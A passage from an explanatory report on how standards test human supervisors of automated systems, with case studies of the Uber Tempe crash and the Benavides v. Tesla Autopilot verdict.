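Some of the missing evidence could come from cars in use. Consumer Reports wants every incident report to state whether the system was outside its operating conditions, whether it had requested intervention, and how many miles had been driven in automated mode. If the system was outside its conditions and had not requested intervention, it had probably failed to detect the departure. Outsiders could use the mileage to begin to estimate how often undetected departures end in an incident, though departures that did no harm would stay hidden. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations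 on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* sensibly treats the rules as a start, not as definitive validation of the technology.

### Watching clinicians use the device

Medical standards come closer to testing the person. IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering for medical devices, covers "use errors", in which something the user does, or fails to do, leads to a result that the manufacturer didn't intend or the user didn't expect. The developer describes who will use the device and where, identifies the situations in which a use error could cause harm, and improves the design through small trials. Finally, it evaluates whether people can use the finished device safely.

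The US Food and Drug Administration's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) gives more detail on that final test. It recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, such as nurses or patients, working in realistic conditions. Participants attempt every "critical task", one where a mistake could cause serious harm, with no more training than real users would get. The researchers watch for errors and near misses, then ask participants what went wrong.

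For the retinal test described earlier, a critical task would be recognising a patient whom the system isn't authorised to examine. Researchers could include a pregnant patient and see whether the clinic's staff ask about pregnancy. If a confusing screen misled a third of users, a test with 15 participants would almost certainly reveal it. If only 5% of users would forget to ask, there is a 46% chance that all 15 would remember. The test is therefore good at finding design flaws but poor at measuring how often people fail. The FDA sets no permitted error rate. It expects the developer to explain each serious error and consider whether a better design would prevent it.

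A session of an hour or two also can't reproduce months of alerts that are usually wrong. Participants know somebody is watching them, and the dangerous situations come one after another. A nurse who handles a sepsis alert correctly in the test may still ignore one on a night shift after dozens of false alerts.

For some software that marks suspicious areas on scans, the FDA also recommends a test in which doctors read the same cases with and without the program's help. The test measures the doctor and the program together, so it can detect automation bias that separate tests would miss. It is the best model here for testing a division of responsibility. However, doctors in these studies often see far more disease than they would at work, which may keep them alert.

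Some tasks are beyond human ability, and no usability test can change that. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from a society for regulatory professionals, describes a robot for eye surgery that may be safer without a person in immediate control, because the surgeon can't sense enough or decide fast enough. It recommends continuous oversight of the robot's work and periodic reviews of patient outcomes. A person can do this supervisory work, but it protects future patients more than the one in surgery.

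### Certifying the organisation

The best-known certificate for AI in general is awarded to organisations rather than to AI systems. It is for compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), which sets requirements for an "AI management system", the policies and routines through which a company handles its AI. An auditor checks that the company assesses risks, assigns roles, monitors its systems and corrects problems. One of the standard's listed controls calls for the company to allocate responsibilities among itself, its suppliers, its customers and other third parties.

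That control would have been relevant to Anthropic's hacking tests, where neither Anthropic nor its contractor knew that the test environment was connected to the internet. An auditor could have asked for the document that made one of them responsible for the connection. The document wouldn't have shown whether the connection was closed, but someone could have checked that in a minute by trying to load a web page. Anthropic had announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, more than a year before the first incident. The auditors didn't necessarily make a mistake, since a certificate covers a defined part of a company's work and isn't a test of each system.

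Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that follows a "harmonised" standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirements once the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards. One draft, prEN 18229-1, covers human oversight, logging and transparency.

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but the work has run late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted special measures to have the most delayed ones ready by the end of 2026. Following a draft gives no presumption of conformity. Until the Commission cites a final version, a developer has no agreed European test for Article 14's requirement that people can oversee its system effectively, and has to show directly that the system meets it.

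### Where there is no pass mark

An assessor with all these documents would have plenty of figures for the equipment and very few for the person.

| Standard or rating | Mainly checks | Figures it sets | No accepted pass mark for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Process | 90% and 99% of drivers, to classify a hazard | Supervising a car that has no fault |
| ISO 21448 | Process | None | The acceptable rate of harm |
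| UN Regulation 157 | Both | At least 10 seconds before an automatic stop | Share of drivers who take over safely |
| UN Regulation 171 | Both | Deadlines for warnings | Share of drivers who intervene in time |
| UN Regulation 185 | Process, with test results as evidence | None for overall safety | Matching a "competent and careful" driver |
| IIHS ratings | Performance | 10, 20 and 35 seconds | Whether an alerted driver acts |
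| IEC 62366-1 and FDA guidance | Process, with a user test | 15 users per group (FDA) | The acceptable rate of use errors |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process | None | The performance of any system or supervisor |

The success rate a product needs from its supervisors depends on how often it needs rescuing, so a single pass mark for all supervisors wouldn't make sense. A developer can calculate the rate from the amount of harm it is prepared to defend. The invented fleet from earlier sections leaves its operating conditions 10,000 times a year. Suppose one in 20 unhandled departures ends in a crash, and the public would tolerate ten such crashes a year. At most 200 departures can then go unhandled, so the detector and the drivers together must handle 98%.

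The most optimistic drivers in the earlier table left 590 departures unhandled. Even if they responded to every alert, they would still have to catch 800 of the 1,000 departures that the detector misses, without an alert. The developer would therefore know, before testing any drivers, that it needs a better detector or an automatic fallback. But the calculation starts from a limit of ten tolerable crashes, which none of these standards provides.

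### A safety case for the supervisor

The American standard UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, offers a way to assemble the evidence. Koopman led the drafting, and the standard first appeared in 2020. It requires a safety case with explicit claims, an argument for each claim and evidence for each argument. An assessor independent of the developer checks the case. UL 4600 contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes that the case must address, but it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. It is meant for vehicles that operate without a human driver, though the method works just as well for a claim about a human driver.

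An assessor should send back the claim that "the supervisor will intervene in time", because it doesn't specify which supervisor, which failures or how often. A testable version might read: "On motorways, at up to 120 km/h and in all permitted weather, at least 95% of ordinary users will avoid a stationary vehicle that the feature has failed to detect." This version holds only if every claim in the next table does.

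| Supporting claim | Evidence an assessor should request | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| She is watching the road | Gaze records from ordinary users after months of use; attempts to fool the camera | UN Regulation 171; IIHS tests |
| She can see the vehicle soon enough | Distances at which people can make it out in fog, rain and low sun | ISO 21448 |
| She realises that the car won't brake | Surprise failures with users who have learned to trust the feature | FDA-style user tests, with many more people |
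| She has time to act | Response times of the slowest drivers; stopping distances on wet roads | Simulator and track trials |
| The car obeys her | Tests of braking and steering overrides, including with faults | ISO 26262 |
| All of this remains true | Incident reports with mileage; new trials after major updates | UN Regulation 171 monitoring |

The third claim is the hardest to verify. Cameras can record the driver's gaze and engineers can measure stopping distances, but her expectation that the car will brake becomes visible only when the car doesn't brake. In the test-track study by Victor and colleagues, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle. If users of this feature behaved the same way, no more than about 72% would avoid the vehicle, even if all the other evidence were perfect. The true figure could be higher, because people may be less wary on a test track than on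 a motorway. The developer would have to run the 59-driver trial described earlier to find out.

UL 4600 also calls for the developer to keep checking its claims after release, using measurements that would show when a claim is no longer true. A useful measurement here would be how often drivers brake late for stationary traffic when there is no alert. A rise after a software update could mean that the feature had improved enough for drivers to stop expecting failures.

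If the trials fall short, better training materials probably won't close a gap of 23 percentage points. The developer could lower the maximum speed, but it would have to repeat the trial, because a lower speed gives drivers more time without changing what they expect. It could withdraw the feature from motorways where stationary traffic is common. Or it could fit a second kind of sensor and make the car brake by itself. The safety case would then need evidence about the sensor instead of most of the evidence about the driver.

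## Apportioning responsibility after a failure

A well-argued safety case can still be wrong, and then someone has to work out which part of the division of responsibility failed. Almost anyone who supervises a machine for hours will look away or hesitate at some point, so an investigator who starts with the supervisor will usually find a culprit quickly. It is better to start with the system's operating conditions and examine the supervisor's conduct once it is clear what she had to deal with.

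### Six questions and the records that answer them

| Question | Records it needs | If they are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Was the system within its operating conditions? | The written conditions, the software version, and the location, speed, weather and light | Nobody can tell whether the system left its conditions or the conditions were wrong |
| Could it have known that it wasn't coping? | Sensor data, and how the software interpreted them at each moment | Investigators depend on simulations, often run by the developer |
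| Did it warn anyone? | The time and type of every alert | A late alert may look like a good one that the supervisor ignored |
| Could the person have acted in the time left? | Video of her eyes and hands, her use of the controls, and tests of visibility and braking | People judge her with hindsight |
| Who set the conditions and the supervision? | Design decisions, contracts, training and staffing plans | Blame tends to stop at the person nearest the failure |
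| Who knew of earlier failures? | Reports of incidents and near misses, and a count of the checks that found nothing | Nobody can tell whether a company didn't know or didn't look |

The same questions apply to an AI agent and a diagnostic program, but instead of road and weather, they concern the agent's permissions and the type of patient the program is used on.

Most of these records will exist only if someone decides to keep them before anything goes wrong. A good example is in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona. The Volvo's standard recorders kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact. Uber's own equipment recorded the whole trip, so investigators could time the software's decisions to a tenth of a second.

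A company could benefit from keeping poor records if courts treated a missing record only as a lack of proof. EU law removes that advantage by presuming a product defective when its manufacturer withholds evidence from a court. The presumption settles who pays but doesn't establish what happened, so a safety investigator should leave that question open.

### Tempe: within the conditions but unable to cope

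On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road when an Uber test car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her. The car met all of Uber's conditions for driving itself, which allowed it to operate by day or night, but only on mapped routes, at up to 45 mph, and not in heavy rain or snow.

The software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings, although Uber had good reason to expect them. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators regularly met people crossing mid-road, and it trained those operators to handle this. The permitted operating conditions therefore included a situation the software couldn't handle, and a detector that checked the car against the list of those conditions would have found nothing wrong.

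The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away, and the software classified her as a vehicle. It then switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". With each new label, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

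The system reported no fault, but the changing labels were evidence that it hadn't identified what was ahead. Uber could have programmed the car to slow down until the label stopped changing.

By the time the software recognised the emergency, avoiding Herzberg would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber was worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently, so it had programmed them to wait one second in such cases before braking or alerting the operator. When that second ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

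The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's design switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, and its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, found on a closed course that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly.

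### What the safety driver could have done

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, would have had a clear view of Herzberg throughout those 5.6 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking within 3.5 seconds of when the car first detected Herzberg, or within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site.

The average take-over time in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed was 2.72 seconds. A driver who took that long after leaving the bend would still have hit Herzberg, but at roughly 15 mph. Someone already watching the road with her hands just above the wheel, as Uber required, should have been faster. The NTSB seems right to conclude that an attentive operator would "likely" have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

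Investigators relying on video alone would have reached a different conclusion. Herzberg becomes visible in the forward-facing recordings only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour of night found that people could see much further than the recordings suggested. A police officer driving the same car slowly towards a colleague with a bicycle could see her from 194 metres away.

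Vasquez was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. She looked down six seconds before impact and up again about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but the tablet's log showed no activity, and her account with a video service had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said she was instead reading a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

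The camera inside the car didn't show what she was looking at, so the records are much stronger evidence that she wasn't watching the road than of what she was watching instead. The difference matters because Uber would bear more responsibility if its own messages had distracted her.

Uber chose how to supervise its operators. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the video.

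Uber also knew that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Managers recorded the violations they found but not how many videos they checked, so nobody can calculate how common violations were. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash.

### What the NTSB and the prosecutors concluded

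The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the "probable cause". It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency. It also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of testing.

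The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", so Uber should have planned for it. But while complacency may explain why her eyes drifted from the road, it doesn't explain why a television show was playing in a car where Uber banned phone use.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. A prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Uber also required her to log events on the tablet, which meant looking away at times. She wasn't logging anything before the crash, so the logging duty doesn't excuse her, but it does undercut the prosecutor's description of her job.

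Uber faced no charge. The law firm Jones Day (2019) quotes a letter in which the prosecutor for a neighbouring county found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She handled the case because the local prosecutor's office had taken part in a safety campaign with Uber. She gave no further reasons, so we can't tell whether she thought Uber had behaved acceptably or thought its conduct didn't fit any offence. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

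Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, was the only person convicted. Elish's "moral crumple zone" would predict this, although Vasquez had far more control than most of the operators Elish had in mind.

### Benavides v. Tesla: the road and the driver

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot is a Level 2 feature, so McGee was supposed to supervise it. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h). According to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), the car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder where Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing. Benavides, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Angulo, was severely injured.

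Part of the dispute was about road type. Brett Schreiber, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said after the verdict that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways, which have no such intersections, but had chosen not to stop drivers from using it elsewhere. Road type is one of the easiest conditions to enforce, because doing so requires only a map and the car's position. Uber's operators could not switch on its software outside the mapped routes. If Schreiber is right, Tesla had a sensible limit but relied on drivers to respect it, whereas Uber enforced its conditions but left a known hazard out of them.

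Tesla (2025) argued in its motion against the verdict that the car had no defect, that the company had given drivers extensive warnings, and that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. It also said after the trial that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. That would help explain why the car didn't slow down, but it doesn't settle whether Autopilot should have been available on that road.

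The two sides also disagreed about why McGee wasn't watching. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026), an article from the legal news service Law360, reports the plaintiffs' argument on appeal that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude he had been misled about Autopilot's safety. Tesla blames his recklessness. Both explanations could be true, because a driver might trust a system too much after hearing its maker's claims and still know that he shouldn't search the floor of a car at 62 mph.

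Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that the injured people in earlier trials had not been bystanders. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking, and the jury put no blame on Tesla. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to supervise Autopilot, so Tesla couldn't answer their claim by pointing to their own carelessness.

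### How a third of the fault became $243 million

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. These percentages are the jurors' judgment of comparative fault, whereas the ResQu share measures influence. Another jury could reasonably have chosen different percentages.

The jury awarded compensatory damages, which cover the plaintiffs' losses, and punitive damages, which punish a defendant and discourage others from doing the same. Tesla owed only its third of the compensatory damages, about $43 million, which implies total losses of about $130 million. The jury awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, more than four-fifths of the $243 million Tesla owed. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

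Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, McGee's fault wouldn't reduce what Tesla owed the plaintiffs. If a court found the car defective and valued the losses the same way, Tesla could owe them the whole $130 million. The directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

Tesla argues that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages awarded against it, which would reduce the total to about $169 million. The reduction depends on counting only Tesla's third of the losses, because three times the full losses would be far more than $200 million. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive award to no more than its compensatory share, for a total of about $85 million. It separately wants the full compensatory award cut to $69 million, which would reduce its third to about $23 million.

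Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's motion in a ruling made public on 20 February 2026. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her as saying that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to overturn the verdict or at least apply the three-to-one limit. In the latest reported step, Tesla again asked on 9 November for the verdict to be vacated (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal appears to be undecided.

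### Why the findings can differ

A safety board, a prosecutor and a civil jury can each name different people as responsible for the same crash without any of them being wrong.

| | Safety investigation | Criminal case | Civil claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What would prevent another crash? | Did this defendant commit this offence? | Who should pay for the loss, and how much? |
| Proof | Investigators' judgment of the evidence | Beyond reasonable doubt | More likely than not; usually more for punitive damages |
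| Possible results | Any number of causes, and recommendations | Guilty or not guilty | Money, sometimes divided by percentage |
| Tempe | Vasquez's distraction, with Uber, Herzberg and Arizona contributing | Guilty plea by Vasquez; no charge against Uber | Settlement by Uber |

The NTSB can list a dead pedestrian and a state agency among the causes because it doesn't decide whether to punish them or make them pay. By regulation, its investigations have "no adverse parties", and it doesn't assign fault or blame. But "probable cause" can easily sound like a verdict, particularly when one person is listed first and a company appears under "contributing".

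A prosecutor has to connect a defined offence to a particular defendant. This is fairly easy when one person looked away from the road, but much harder when one team switched off the emergency braking, another removed the second operator, and a manager didn't review the videos. Each of these decisions might look defensible alone, even if together they left one distracted person as the last safeguard. The lack of a charge against Uber is therefore weak evidence that it tested its cars safely.

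Unlike a criminal court, a civil jury can divide fault between a careless driver and a careless company. But the percentages a jury assigns don't show what change would have prevented the crash, and a private settlement produces no finding.

US law also bars the use of NTSB accident reports as evidence in civil actions for damages. A company can therefore be more open with investigators than it would be with an opponent in court. Uber gave the NTSB its data and took part in the investigation. However, the rule means that a jury has to learn what happened from other witnesses and documents.

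### Does blaming the maker make drivers careless?

A manufacturers' trade association told the appeals court that the Tesla verdict would improperly punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). A related worry is that drivers will take less care if they expect the manufacturer to pay. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

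The worry has some force against a rule that makes the manufacturer pay for everything, but much less against a split verdict. McGee bore two-thirds of the fault, and a driver who looks away still risks injury, prosecution and a licence ban. Someone reaching for a dropped phone probably isn't thinking about how a jury would divide the damages.

The Tempe crash also suggests that the threat of being fired has a limited effect on attention. Uber fired nine operators for using a phone, yet Vasquez spent a third of the trip looking down. One case can't show how drivers in general respond, but this one fits the evidence that people stop watching a system that usually works.

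Blaming only the driver would give the maker less reason to take care. Suppose a map-based block on unsuitable roads would cost Tesla $50 million and prevent one crash with losses of $130 million. The block is worth having, but if Tesla expected to pay only a third of the losses, about $43 million, it would save money by leaving the block out. If it expected to pay nothing, it would have even less reason to include one. Punitive damages can correct this, although $200 million is far more than this example requires. An award that large is easier to justify if most such crashes never lead to a payment.

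### Turning the findings into changes

The right repair depends on what the investigation finds. If the system failed within its stated conditions, the developer should narrow those conditions or improve the system to handle them. If the system left those conditions without detecting that it had, it needs a better detector or an enforced limit. If the supervisor had a fair chance to act and didn't, the supervision has to change. If she had no chance, the duty should move to the system or to someone else.

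After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its test conditions, its software and its supervision of drivers. It cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph and limited testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It changed the software to expect people to cross mid-road and to keep a record of an object's past positions when it reclassified the object. It also removed the one-second delay before emergency braking and left Volvo's automatic braking system switched on. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

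The city of Tempe, unlike Uber, could change the central reservation beside the crash site. Its decorative brick pattern looked like a footpath, although signs prohibited crossing there. The city replaced the bricks with rocks and added more signs.

A change still needs testing. Uber simulated the crash with its new software and found that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. This shows that the software could handle that crossing, but it might still fail in others. Uber would also need to test it with people who walk at other speeds, stop halfway or push something the software hasn't encountered.

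The new supervision needs testing as well. Vasquez looked down for 34% of her last trip. With a camera in every car, Uber could measure that percentage for all its operators and find out whether the chime had lowered it.
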